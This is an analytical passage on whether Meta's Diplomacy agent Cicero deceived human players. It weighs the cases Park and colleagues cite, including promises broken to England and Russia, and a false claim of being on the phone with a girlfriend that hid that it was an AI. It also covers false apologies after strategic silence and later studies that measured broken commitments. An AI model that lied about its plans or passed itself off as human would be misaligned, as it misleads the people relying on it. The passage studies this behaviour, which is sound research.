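The planner did use England's trust in one sense, because it predicted England's orders partly from the conversation in which England accepted the offer. By the behavioural definition, this is a clear example of deception. To establish that it was premeditated, one would need to know Cicero's planned orders when it wrote to England, not just the messages.

#### The demilitarised zone

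In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to create a demilitarised zone, an area that both players promise to keep their units out of. Soon afterwards, it proposed to Germany that they attack England. Park and colleagues call this a betrayal and say that Cicero systematically betrayed allies who were no longer useful.

Cicero most likely changed its plan after making the agreement. A demilitarised zone is meant to let both players move their units elsewhere, which can make a later attack profitable. It also usually lasts for more than one turn, so Cicero's planner would not have checked whether keeping it made sense in the long run. The case still counts against Cicero as an ally, because a player who abandons an agreement soon after making it is unreliable, whatever the plan was at the time.

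#### Austria's attack on Russia

In a case Belfield described in 2022, Cicero, playing Austria, made a non-aggression agreement with a human playing Russia and later attacked Russia. When the human asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to take guaranteed gains in Turkey and then betray Austria.

This may be true. Cicero's planner always allowed for other players breaking their word, and it may have predicted that Russia would attack. But Cicero's explanations are weak evidence of its reasons. Its intents contained moves but not the reasons for them, and the language model was bad at justifying moves. The model may have written what a human player would say after a stab. The attack looks like another changed plan, although the exchange doesn't show when Cicero decided on it.

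#### The phone call

Cicero once went offline for ten minutes because of a technical fault. When it came back, a human player asked where it had been, and it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Emily Dinan, one of its developers, made the exchange public in 2022. Park and colleagues call the reply a bald-faced lie and suggest that it may have helped Cicero by making the other player trust it as a human.

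The statement was certainly false, but it probably had no strategic purpose. Cicero's planner considered only how messages would affect the current turn's moves, so it could not calculate any long-term benefit of seeming human. People make excuses like this in online games, and the language model had learned to imitate them. Meta's list of blocked words was meant only to make such inventions less frequent.

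This case still deserves attention because Cicero's excuse misled someone about whether they were talking to a person. People who play Diplomacy accept that others may lie about their moves, but the league's players had not agreed to this kind of lie for this particular game.

The four cases can be sorted as follows:

| Case | Most likely explanation | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Support for England in the North Sea | Premeditated deception, an inconsistency or a plan that changed twice | What Cicero planned when it made the promise |
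| Demilitarised zone with England | Changed plan | Whether Cicero was already planning to attack |
| Austria's attack on Russia | Changed plan | When the plan changed, and whether the stated reason was true |
| The phone call | False filler, with no plan behind it | Whether it made the other player more trusting |

The evidence therefore supports Park and colleagues' claim that Cicero broke agreements and told people false things. Their claim that this was premeditated depends on the North Sea case, where premeditation is plausible but unproven.

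### Whether a few cases are enough

Park and colleagues presumably chose their examples because the examples were striking. They say they found many others that Meta had not reported but give no total. Whether this matters depends on which of Meta's claims one is testing.

A single case can disprove Lewis's claim that Cicero would never intentionally stab an ally. The promise to England is such a case if Cicero's planned orders already conflicted with it. "Largely honest" could still be true if several of the 5,277 messages Cicero sent in the league were dishonest, so testing it requires counting the dishonest ones.

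Meta's own tests allow a rough estimate of how often Cicero's messages contradicted its plan at the moment it sent them. Experts found 20 contradictions in 1,013 messages from an early version of the agent. The check that Meta then added would have removed 13 of these and 24% of the other messages, leaving 7 contradictions among about 760 messages, or just under 1%. In a different test, on situations that experts had picked as interesting, about 7% of unfiltered messages contradicted the plan, and the same check would reduce this to a little over 3%.

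If these rates held in the league, Cicero sent about 50 to 180 messages that contradicted its plan, or roughly one to four per game. That would be consistent with "largely honest" in Meta's sense. But the estimate leaves out promises that Cicero made sincerely and later broke, so it is a poor measure of how far an ally could rely on Cicero. Wongkamjan and colleagues examined that question in new games.

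Park and colleagues also suggest that deception helped Cicero win game 438141, where it finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. This is possible, but one game cannot show how much the deception contributed. Cicero planned its moves well and often beat people without any known deception.

### Lying in a game that allows it

An obvious defence of Cicero is that lying is part of Diplomacy. Players know that promises aren't binding, and someone who believes a false one loses only a game. Computer opponents in other strategy games may also sign a peace treaty and attack a few turns later, and few people would see this as a sign of dangerous AI.

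This is a good answer to the charge that Cicero wronged its opponents by betraying them, but it doesn't address Park and colleagues' main point, that Meta tried to build an honest agent, said publicly that it had largely succeeded, and was apparently unaware of how the agent sometimes behaved. Their survey also treats a poker program's bluffs as deception, but nobody had advertised that program as honest. If developers can misjudge an agent's honesty in a board game where every message is recorded, they could make the same mistake where the stakes are higher.

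The failure was narrower than Park and colleagues' language suggests. Meta's team trained an agent whose messages were supposed to match its current plan, but left it free to change that plan whenever it found a better move. It was not an honest agent that later learned to lie. The team made this choice knowingly, giving Cicero a low λ so that it could depart from what a person would probably do, and most of the broken promises follow from it. Their mistake was to call the result honest without explaining that an honest promise might last only until the next message.

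Meta did not defend its original claims when the survey appeared in *Patterns*. According to a May 2024 report by the news agency AFP, carried by SpaceDaily, the company did not contest the claim that Cicero had deceived people. Meta called Cicero "purely a research project", said that its models were trained only to play Diplomacy, and said that it had no plans to use the research, or anything learned from it, in its products.

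Meta's reply is relevant to how much harm Cicero itself could do, which is very little. In it, Meta did not say whether it still considered Cicero largely honest, and did not explain the North Sea messages.

Park and colleagues want regulators to treat any AI system capable of deception as at least high-risk, including single-purpose systems. Applied literally, this would subject a poker program to rules for risk assessment, record-keeping and human oversight, which seems excessive. They make a better case for laws that require AI systems to identify themselves. Such a law would have directly addressed the phone call, and Meta's researchers mentioned disclosure rules as a possible safeguard.

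Outside researchers could also settle such disputes more easily if developers published an agent's plans alongside its messages. For human players, the only comparable evidence is their own reports. In *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020) asked Diplomacy players to mark each message they sent as true or false, and to mark whether they believed each message they received. Cicero could not reliably label its own messages this way, but its intents could take the place of those labels.

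### When other players punish broken agreements

An agent could keep all its promises if its program ruled out any move that broke one. In Cicero's rule, this would amount to an infinite penalty for breaking a promise. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues tested agents like this at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and published the results in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022), in the same month as the *Science* paper on Cicero.

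Their agents negotiated formal contracts for the next turn instead of using ordinary language. In a peace contract, two players agreed not to attack each other's units or supply centres and not to support anyone else's attack on them. The other kind of contract specified every order that both players would give. The agents simulated what might happen under each contract and looked for ones that benefited both sides.

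When everyone kept their agreements, agents that could negotiate contracts won up to 2.5 times as often as otherwise identical agents that could not. The researchers then added "deviators", agents that were free to break contracts. The simplest kind made agreements and then chose its moves as if it had not. A more sophisticated kind assumed that its partner would keep the contract and looked for the best response. It won two to three times as often as opponents that always kept their word.

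Cicero chose its moves similarly to the second kind of deviator, with only a small bonus for doing what it had said. It was more cautious in that it allowed for the chance that the other player would break the agreement too.

Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. Some agents stopped negotiating with anyone who had broken a contract with them. Others went further and tried to hurt the offender for the rest of the game. Instead of choosing the move with the best value for themselves, these sanctioning agents maximised:

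own chance of winning − α × the offender's chance of winning

The researchers set α to 1. Suppose that one move gives the sanctioning agent a 20% chance of winning and the offender 25%, while another gives them 18% and 10%. Subtracting the offender's chance from the agent's gives −5 for the first move and 8 for the second. The agent therefore chooses the second, which lowers its own chance by two percentage points and the offender's by fifteen.

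Refusing to negotiate reduced the deviators' advantage, and sanctions reduced it more. When most players were sanctioning agents, deviators won less often than the agents that kept their agreements.

Kramár and colleagues then tested an adaptive deviator, which kept its contracts until the immediate gain from breaking one was large enough and the other players' ability to retaliate was low enough. They tuned both thresholds to maximize its wins against six sanctioning agents. The best version kept 99.8% of its peace contracts and 99.7% of its detailed ones. It broke contracts late in the game, on average in turn 82 of about 101 with peace contracts. Across all games, it won only 1.7% more often than the sanctioning agents with peace contracts and 1.0% more often with detailed ones.

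Cicero won just over half of the games in which it broke an agreement, but this doesn't show that the betrayals caused the wins. It waited until its opponents were weak before betraying them, so it was probably already ahead.

These results suggest that Cicero may have been unreliable mainly because its planner did not calculate how breaking a promise would affect an opponent's later behaviour, rather than because it was skilled at lying. The adapted deviator kept its word because it had learned, from games in which others retaliated, that breaking it led to worse results. Cicero's opponents could retaliate too, and people often do. An agent that took retaliation into account would probably have kept more of its promises. It might also have become better at choosing when to betray someone, especially in a league where every game ended in 1908 and nobody could retaliate after the last turn.

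Raising λ in Cicero's rule would have been a cruder solution. Increasing it from 0.003 to 0.03 would have raised the penalty for breaking the promise in the earlier example from 1.35 to 13.5 points. But the anchor policy covers all of a player's orders, not only the promised ones, so Cicero would also have copied more of people's ordinary mistakes.

How well sanctions would work among people is uncertain. Punishing someone also hurts the punisher, and Kramár and colleagues found that agents might gain by leaving it to others or by starting to break agreements themselves. They suggest that playing repeatedly against the same opponents would give agents more reason to cooperate. Cicero's league hid usernames, so its players had little of this incentive.

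The formal contracts also made every breach easy to detect. In ordinary language, players can disagree about what they agreed to, and an ally who has muddled an order looks the same as one who has lied. In the North Sea case, even a sanctioning agent playing England would have found nothing to punish if Cicero, as France, only encouraged Germany to attack. A peace contract forbids France to attack England or to support a German attack with its own units, but it does not forbid France to encourage one.

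## Promises, lies and persuasion measured in new games, 2024

Park and colleagues accused Cicero of deception based on a few striking cases. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan and colleagues, a group from four universities, ran new games using the code Meta had released. They checked every message against the orders that followed to measure how often Cicero broke its word and whether it did so more than people do. Per message, Cicero broke fewer commitments than its human opponents did, but they suspected it of lying twice as often as they suspected each other. It was also worse than they were at changing people's minds.

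### The new games

The researchers ran 24 games. Each had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats, for a total of 69 human seats and 99 Cicero seats. They recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Each game lasted 14 movement turns, or seven game years, and allowed ten minutes per turn, twice as long as in Meta's league.

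Unlike the people in the league, these players knew from the start that they were facing a computer. During the game, they guessed which opponents were Cicero. Before each round of talks, they entered the moves they were planning. They also marked every message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and every message they received as true or a lie. Cicero didn't label its messages, but the researchers logged its planned moves.

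The games produced 27,665 messages. Cicero sent 20,270 of them, about 205 per seat, while people sent about 107 per seat.

### Turning messages into moves

To compare promises with orders automatically, the researchers translated messages into *abstract meaning representation* (AMR), a machine-readable notation that records who does what to whom. Annotators first translated 8,878 passages from human games, using extra vocabulary for actions such as demilitarising a border. About half of the passages contained nothing about moves. Only 598 contained complete information, and most of the others left out something players could see on the map, such as which unit would move.

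The researchers then trained a parser to do the translation. Its score rose from 22.8 to 66.6 on a standard measure of how closely two AMR translations match, where 100 is perfect. It still made enough errors to affect the results.

Suppose that player i writes to player j about a move a. Call the orders that a player finally submits F, and the moves that the player was planning before the talks P. The symbol ∈ means "is one of" and ∉ means "is not one of". The two measures are:

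- *Broken commitment:* i says that i will make move a, but a ∉ Fᵢ.
- *Persuasion:* i suggests that j make move a, and a ∉ Pⱼ but a ∈ Fⱼ.

Agreeing to someone else's proposal counts as a commitment. For example, suppose Germany plans to send a fleet to the North Sea, and England suggests Sweden instead. If Germany agrees and goes to Sweden, England has persuaded it. If Germany agrees but then goes to Denmark, it has broken a commitment.

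If Germany promises England that it will go to Sweden and then doesn't, the researchers count this as deception because England may have relied on the promise. They do so even if Germany meant to go and changed its mind because France looked threatening. This is a sensible measure of reliability, but it can't identify premeditated deception. The published results don't separate promises that contradicted Cicero's plan from promises that it made sincerely and then dropped, so they don't test Meta's narrower claim about honesty.

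### Who broke more commitments

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.58% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

By this count, people broke commitments to each other about twice as often as Cicero broke commitments to them. But a rate per message makes players who send more messages look more honest. A player who makes one false promise in 20 messages has half the rate of a player who makes one in 10, though each has let an ally down once.

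Counting broken commitments per seat removes most of the difference between Cicero and people. Cicero broke 130 commitments in 99 seats, or 1.3 per seat, and people broke 98 in 69 seats, or 1.4 per seat.

The rate that matters to a human player is how often a given opponent will break a commitment to them. The researchers did not publish the number of humans in each game, but the totals imply between 262 and 280 cases of a Cicero dealing with a human, and between 134 and 152 of a human dealing with another human, counting each direction separately. Cicero therefore broke about one commitment for every five people it dealt with, while humans broke about one for every four. That difference could easily be chance, because Cicero broke only 53 commitments and humans only 35.

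The number of promises would be a better denominator than any of these. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), a study of newer language models, reports betrayals as a share of promises made. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* does not report this share for Cicero or its opponents.

The detector also made many mistakes. In a sample of 4,792 messages, it flagged 39 as deceptive, and experts agreed with 20, a precision of 0.51. The experts found 28 deceptive messages in the sample, so the detector's recall was 0.71. In one false alarm, Italy promised to retreat to Budapest if Turkey drove its unit out of Serbia. The parser interpreted this as a promise to move to Serbia.

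Perhaps half of the 53 commitments to humans that the detector flagged Cicero for breaking were false alarms, and the detector missed some real ones. The effect on the comparison between Cicero and people depends on how the errors were split between them, and the sample isn't broken down by sender. If the same share of flags was wrong for both, people still broke commitments twice as often per message. If honest messages from both set off false alarms at the same rate, about 0.4%, the true rates would be roughly 0.5% for Cicero and 1.6% for people writing to each other, which is a wider gap. The gap would disappear if flags on human messages were only half as reliable as flags on Cicero's.

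### Promises the detector could not see

The detector looked for specific moves and checked only the previous message for context, so it missed promises about alliances. In one game, a human playing Italy deceived Cicero, playing Turkey, by agreeing to work together against Austria, but the agreement named no move that the detector could compare with Italy's orders. The detector also missed a case in another game where Germany and France agreed over a long conversation to keep their border clear and Germany then moved into Ruhr. Two of the cases that Park and colleagues described, the demilitarised zone with England and the non-aggression agreement with Russia, were promises of this general kind.

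A detector like this may miss most human lies in Diplomacy. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, sorted 842 lies that players had marked in twelve human-only games. Only 286, about a third, were about moves. The others included false excuses, pretended loyalty and withheld information.

The same study introduced a more precise detector that uses Cicero's value function to judge whether an offer is too good to be true. It estimates how much the recipient would gain if the sender kept the promise, how much the recipient would lose if the sender broke it, and how much the sender would gain if the recipient went along with the offer. A classifier combines these estimates with the wording of the message. In a test on 1,000 messages containing 80 lies, 95% of the messages it flagged were lies, but it caught only 24% of the lies. Two thirds of the lies it missed contained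 no proposal that could be checked against the board.

Cicero could also mislead people by saying nothing. Markus Zijlstra, the Diplomacy expert who helped develop it, describes this in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). When Cicero was about to attack a player, or do something else the player would dislike, its filters could reject every honest message it generated, so it stopped writing. If it still planned to work with that player, it quite often began the next turn by apologising for not having seen their message in time. Zijlstra says this worked surprisingly well as long as Cicero didn't try it repeatedly on the same person.

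The apology was false, but it was about the past, so the detector had no order to check it against. When Cicero went silent, there was no message to count. Humans also go quiet before an attack and make excuses afterwards, so it isn't clear whether a fuller count would make Cicero look better or worse than them.

### Suspicions and admitted lies

Players marked 14.4% of the messages they received from Cicero as lies (1,005 of 6,960), compared with 7.1% of the messages they received from other people (162 of 2,276).

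These suspicions are weak evidence that Cicero lied. People marked 45 of their messages to each other as lies, and the recipients spotted five of them. They also suspected 157 messages from people who had not marked them as lies. Players were probably no better at judging Cicero, and they knew that some of their opponents were programs.

Cicero's messages also gave players reasons for distrust that had little to do with broken promises. In 42 survey responses, 17% agreed that the AI players communicated transparently, and 45% agreed that the human players did. Just over half disagreed that they could make plans with the AIs. Jonathan May, one of the Cicero researchers, called its messages over a game "garbage" that doesn't reflect what Cicero is doing, in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024).

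May's description is stronger than the measurements support. The detector flagged fewer than one in 100 of Cicero's messages as conflicting with its orders, and some of those were false alarms. The description may still be fair for remarks about friendship, motives or past turns. Cicero's intents did not cover these remarks, and people use them to judge whether an ally is sincere.

The players admitted to 318 lies, 273 of them to Cicero. The researchers calculated lie rates of 3.7% to Cicero and 0.6% to humans by dividing both counts by all 7,395 messages that people sent. This exaggerates the difference, because people sent more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to each other. Dividing by the messages sent to each kind of recipient gives 5.3% for Cicero and 2.0% for humans.

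People therefore lied to Cicero more than two and a half times as often as to each other. The researchers suggest that players thought Cicero wouldn't hold a grudge, which would have been fairly accurate. But in the twelve human-only games, where players also labelled their own lies, 4.9% of messages were lies. By that standard, people lied to Cicero about as often as Diplomacy players normally lie to each other, and they were unusually honest with the other humans in their games. Perhaps they saw the other humans as natural partners against the bots.

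Admitted lies and broken commitments are largely different things. Experts reviewed 1,611 messages that people had sent. The senders had marked 75 as lies and the experts identified 16 as broken commitments, but only three messages were in both groups. One player promised to keep Burgundy clear, marked the promise as true and then moved there. With so little overlap, it would be a mistake to compare the lies that humans admitted with the commitments that Cicero broke.

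### Telling Cicero from people

The researchers scored players' guesses about who was a bot with an *F-score*, which combines precision and recall:

F = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The average was 0.58 after the first movement turn and 0.81 by the end of the game. People who had never played against Cicero reached 0.77. The researchers conclude that players can reliably identify Cicero once they know it might be playing.

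An F-score of 0.81 is not much better than a player could get by calling every opponent a bot, because most of the opponents were bots. In a game with three humans, each human faces four Ciceros and two people. Calling all six bots gives a precision of 4/6 and a recall of 1, for an F-score of 0.80. Averaged over the 24 games, this strategy would score between 0.76 and 0.81, assuming the researchers calculated the F-score in the usual way, with Cicero as the class to be detected.

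Players lied to Cicero more than to people and suspected it more, so they can't have been guessing blindly. Returning players were also better at identifying Cicero. But the F-score alone doesn't show that players could pick out a single Cicero among six humans, the setup in Meta's league.

### Changing someone's mind

About 8% of messages from both humans and Cicero tried to persuade someone to make a particular move. The success rates were quite different:

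| Sender | Success with humans | Success with Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

The persuasion detector was more accurate than the one for broken commitments, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.72. People were clearly more willing to change their moves for another person than for Cicero. This may have been because Cicero argued badly, because players had worked out that it was a bot, or both. The result might have been different in Meta's league, where nobody knew about Cicero, but Meta did not record what Cicero's opponents were planning before they talked.

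The definition also captures some kinds of persuasion better than others. It excludes suggestions that the recipient was already planning to follow, and Cicero's planner chose its requests from moves that the other player was reasonably likely to make. It also excludes messages that reassure an ally about an existing plan, though these can be valuable, and messages that talk a neighbour out of an attack without suggesting what to do instead.

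As with broken promises, Cicero partly made up for its low success rate by writing more. If 8% is accurate for both, Cicero persuaded people about 60 times and people persuaded each other about 40 times. For both Cicero and the human players, that is 0.2 to 0.3 successes per game for each person they dealt with.

Cicero itself was hard to persuade, as one would expect from a planner that gave conversations so little weight.

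### How much better Cicero played

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, which the researchers describe as nearly every game and as strong evidence of superhuman strategy. But Cicero held 59% of the seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every seat had had the same chance. Cicero's seats won 20% of the time and human seats won 6%. This advantage is large and unlikely to be due to chance, but it is smaller than the ratio of 20 wins to four.

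The average number of supply centres at the end of the game is more informative, because it compares people and Cicero playing the same country:

| Country | Human | Cicero | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1.0 | 7.9 | 6.9 |
| England | 2.4 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| France | 6.7 | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| Germany | 4.7 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| Italy | 3.9 | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Russia | 3.3 | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| Turkey | 1.1 | 6.9 | 5.8 |

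Cicero did better than people with every country. Weighting all seven equally, it averaged 6.0 centres and people averaged 3.3. Two thirds of the gap comes from Austria and Turkey, where the human players were close to elimination. With the other five countries, Cicero's lead averaged 1.3 centres.

The researchers suggest that people kept up with Cicero when playing Italy because Italy has to coordinate its armies and fleets carefully, while Austria, with its short coastline, needs less coordination. This explanation is speculative because people played each country only about ten times, ranging from five for England to 14 for France.

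*Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result from a later set of twelve games in the same format. Cicero won eight of them against 41 human players, some of them complete beginners. If Cicero filled the other 43 seats, it would have won about six games if every seat had an equal chance. The human players also received advice from Cicero on some turns, which probably helped them.

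In both sets of games, people faced several copies of Cicero at once. The copies shared the same networks, which had learned to predict coordinated play, so they may have cooperated more easily with each other than with a human. The results therefore don't show how one Cicero would do against six people who knew about it and were free to ally against it.

### Whether talking helped Cicero win

To see how much conversation contributed, the researchers also ran 180 games with seven Ciceros and no people. In each game, they let three randomly chosen copies send messages and kept the other four silent. The three talkers used one of these forms of communication, for 60 games each:

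- ordinary language, as in Cicero's games with people
- only messages about moves that the AMR parser could read
- random messages from old human games, matched for sender, recipient and year

A regression estimated how the form of communication and the choice of country affected the final number of centres. Messages about moves did best, but they added only 0.2 centres compared with random messages (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9), and neither form of meaningful communication was significantly better than random messages. Playing France instead of Russia, the median country, added 2.8 centres (2.0 to 3.6).

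Good messages thus helped Cicero little in games against itself, which fits Meta's 2022 simulations against six Ciceros. But the confidence interval includes a gain of 0.9 centres. An average player ends with fewer than five, so that would be an improvement of almost a fifth. Comparing communication with the country a player draws may also understate the importance of communication, because the draw is random and communication is the only one of the two that players can improve.

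Copies of Cicero may have had little to tell each other, because they used the same planner and networks and could predict each other fairly well without messages. Other programs have gained much more from communicating. The 2.5-fold advantage that Kramár and colleagues found came from contracts on exact orders, but even agents that could agree only on peace won up to 56% more often than agents that did not communicate. The advantage grew with the number of agents able to negotiate. Agreements in those games were binding, unlike Cicero's.

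None of these experiments measured how much Cicero's messages helped it against people. The researchers planned another five to ten games in which Cicero could send humans only messages about moves, but reported no results from them. Such games, ideally along with some in which Cicero sent no messages, would measure the effect much more directly than games among copies of Cicero.

Conversation probably matters when people play each other. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label eight negotiation tactics in human games from webDiplomacy, including discussing moves, building rapport and apologising. Players who used any of the eight tended to gain more centres that year. The strongest correlation, for discussing moves, was a modest 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in gains.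 Eventual winners also used the tactics more often than losers who held the same number of centres. This doesn't prove that talking caused the gains, since a player with good prospects has more to discuss and more people who want to discuss it.

The twelve games run by Gu and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of Cicero's own messages. On each turn, they randomly gave each player Cicero's suggested moves, its suggested messages, both or neither. Players gained most from getting both. Suggested moves alone helped slightly, while suggested messages alone hurt. Cicero's messages may therefore have been useful mainly to a player who also had the plan behind them, as Cicero always did. Experienced players accepted only 3.4% of the messages and 6.4% of the moves, while beginners accepted 6.3% of the messages and 32.6% of the moves.

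## Language models and small specialised players since Cicero, 2025 and 2026

Research since Cicero shows fairly clearly that a small system can out-plan people. Two small agents that learned through self-play have beaten the best human players of their games, though neither game involves negotiation. In Diplomacy, the new agents have played only against other programs. None of this work repeated Cicero's human trial by having a new agent negotiate with people, so there is still little evidence of how well the new agents can persuade people.

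*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) presents Ataraxos, an agent for the board wargame Stratego. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) presents an agent for the online strategy game Generals.io. *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a language model to choose moves in Diplomacy without messages. *Democratizing Diplomacy* tests general language models in the full game, with messages.

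| System | Size | Training for the game | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ataraxos | Three transformer networks | Self-play on 16 graphics processors for a week, then 4 for four days | A human champion | 15 wins, 1 loss, 4 draws |
| Generals.io agent | 15.35 million parameters | Self-play on 4 graphics processors for a week | The two highest-rated humans | 189–67 and 32–18 |
| DipLLM | 8 billion parameters | Further training on games played by a program | Other programs | 23.0% of the score (equal share 14.3%) |
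| Mistral-Small | 24 billion parameters | None | Six copies of another 24-billion-parameter model | 31.1 points on a different scale |

### Beating champions without negotiating

In Stratego, two players each secretly arrange 40 pieces and try to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights, so players have to guess the ranks of their opponent's pieces and avoid revealing their own. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements.

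Ataraxos learned only from games against itself. One network arranges its pieces, another chooses moves, and a third guesses the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, it runs a search:

1. The guessing network draws possible arrangements of the hidden pieces, based on the game so far.
2. For each candidate move, Ataraxos plays on from these positions, using the move network for both sides, and estimates who is ahead at the end.
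3. It averages the estimates for each move, gives the better moves a higher probability, and draws its move from the new policy.

Against the champion, it played out 1,000 continuations of 40 moves each, which took about 1.26 seconds per move.

The third step is closely related to piKL, Cicero's planning method. Write Q(a) for the estimated value of move a, π₀ for the move network's policy, and ρ for a policy that moves at random. The search looks for the policy π that maximises:

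Σ π(a) Q(a) − α × KL(π ‖ ρ) − κ × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here α and κ set the penalties for departing from random play and from the network's policy. The same steps as for piKL give:

π(a) is proportional to [ρ(a)^α × π₀(a)^κ × exp(Q(a))]^(1 ÷ (α + κ))

If α is zero, this is the piKL formula, with π₀ as the anchor policy and κ as the anchor strength. Unlike Cicero, whose anchor came from human games, Ataraxos needs no human games, and the pull towards random play keeps it from becoming predictable. When Sokota and colleagues relaxed that pull too quickly in training, the agent improved fast at first, then stopped learning and was often easy to exploit.

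The champion, Pim Niemeijer, has won four world titles. He played the 20 games over three weeks and knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, so he could look for weaknesses and prepare between games. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, an archive of the games, reports that another former world champion considered these conditions a large handicap for the program. If the two had been equally strong and the games independent, the chance of Ataraxos winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games would have been about 1 in 3,900. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against people attending the 2025 world championship.

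Sokota and colleagues put the training cost at a few thousand dollars. They estimate that self-play cost about one five-hundredth as much as in a 2022 industrial project that did not reach the level of the best humans.

The Generals.io agent is simpler still. In the game, two players expand across a grid, see only the squares next to their own territory, and try to capture each other's base. A public scoreboard shows each side's total land and army. Straka and colleagues trained a single network of 15.35 million parameters, about the size of the networks in Cicero's planner, and rewarded it only for winning. The agent plays without searching, and it ran fast enough on a laptop processor to keep up with the game's two moves per second.

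This agent came first in all ten weekly rankings while it was on the public site and won 946 of its 1,147 rated games. The network also seems to have learned to work out where the enemy's base is. In turns after the two sides had met but before the base was visible, one of its internal components focused on the correct block of nine squares 32% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a random guess.

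These are strong results against people, and they show that an agent can handle hidden information and bluff without a large model. But both contests are two-player zero-sum games, where self-play can work without any knowledge of human habits. Neither agent had to persuade an opponent or decide whether to trust one.

Sokota and colleagues applied their methods to games with partners. Their agents set new records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and beat the best existing programs at *dou dizhu*, in which two players team up against a third. In the *dou dizhu* tests, however, the same agent controlled both partners, so it did not face the problem that DORA, the Diplomacy agent trained without human games, had with partners whose habits differed from its own.

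MIT News' *With most information hidden, the game Stratego had stumped AI* (2026), a summary of press coverage, suggests that Ataraxos could one day help with real decisions that involve hidden information. Sokota and colleagues add that this depends on whether someone can build a fast and accurate simulator of the problem. Ataraxos finished 163 million games in training, but nobody has a comparable simulator of how people respond to promises and threats.

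### A language model that plays Diplomacy silently

Xu and colleagues made DipLLM by *fine-tuning* Llama 3, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples of one task. DipLLM plays Diplomacy without messages, so it uses language only to read the position and write orders.

Like DipNet, the 2019 agent that imitates human moves, DipLLM chooses an order for one unit at a time, taking into account those already chosen, so it never has to compare trillions of complete sets of orders.

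In principle, this loses nothing. Suppose the planner wants a player's two armies to coordinate as follows:

| | Second army attacks | Second army supports |
|---|---|---|
| First army attacks | 5% | 60% |
| First army supports | 30% | 5% |

The first army should attack 65% of the time. When it does, the second should support it about 92% of the time (60 ÷ 65). Multiplying 65% by 92% gives the original 60%. Xu and colleagues proved that the same holds for any number of units.

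They produced the training examples in four steps:

1. DipNet played games of Diplomacy.
2. In each position, piKL used DipNet as its anchor policy and estimated the value of up to 50 sets of orders.
3. The researchers split the sets into single orders and described the position and any earlier orders in text.
4. They trained Llama 3 to write the next order, giving more weight to orders from sets with a higher estimated value.

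Both the fine-tuning and the division into single orders were necessary. Against six copies of DipNet, a fine-tuned model that wrote all its orders at once scored 0.8%. A model without fine-tuning that wrote them one unit at a time scored 9.9%, and the full DipLLM scored 29.4%.

The main comparison used a mixed group of agents, none of which searched during play:

| Agent | Average score | Games won outright |
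|---|---|---|
| DipLLM | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| Cicero | 20.8% | 20.5% |
| DNVI (DORA's method, starting from human games) | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DORA | 5.7% | 4.7% |
| DipNet | 1.8% | 1.1% |

DipLLM's lead over Cicero is small but well outside the error margins of a few tenths of a point. However, Cicero played those games without search, which was the source of much of its strength. Xu and colleagues therefore also had DipLLM play against six Ciceros that did search. They report that DipLLM still won more than an equal share of games, even as they gave Cicero more rounds of search.

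Another of their tests makes this result less certain. They gave DipLLM a light search, which raised its score from 16.7% to 20.2%. The opponents are listed as DipNet in the text but as Cicero in the caption of the results. Cicero seems more likely, since DipLLM scored far more than 16.7% against DipNet elsewhere. If so, DipLLM without search won only 13.1% of games outright against Cicero, slightly less than an equal share. The safest reading is that DipLLM plays at about Cicero's level in silent games against programs.

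Xu and colleagues say that DipLLM needed only 1.5% of the data used to train Cicero. They estimated Cicero's data from the number of graphics processors it used, because its developers had not published an exact figure. The percentage excludes the huge amount of text used to train Llama 3 and the human games used to train DipNet, so it measures only the extra data a general model needs once those resources exist.

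DipLLM is also large by Cicero's standards, with three times as many parameters as Cicero's language model. Players send no messages in this version of the game, so Cicero's moves presumably came from its much smaller policy network. If that network has about 12 million parameters, DipLLM is more than 600 times larger. DipLLM does play faster, taking 10–20% of Cicero's time per turn.

Specialised training still mattered more than general ability. DipLLM scored 60.7% in a group with three general models from 2024 and early 2025 that had not been trained for Diplomacy. Of these, o3-mini scored 16.3%, DeepSeek-R1 14.6% and GPT-4o 3.7%.

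DipLLM can also mislead opponents through its moves, without making a promise, as a feint does in Generals.io. In a game that Xu and colleagues selected, it played England and used two armies to keep French units busy in the north while its fleets went behind them and took the Mid-Atlantic. A few turns later, it had conquered all of France.

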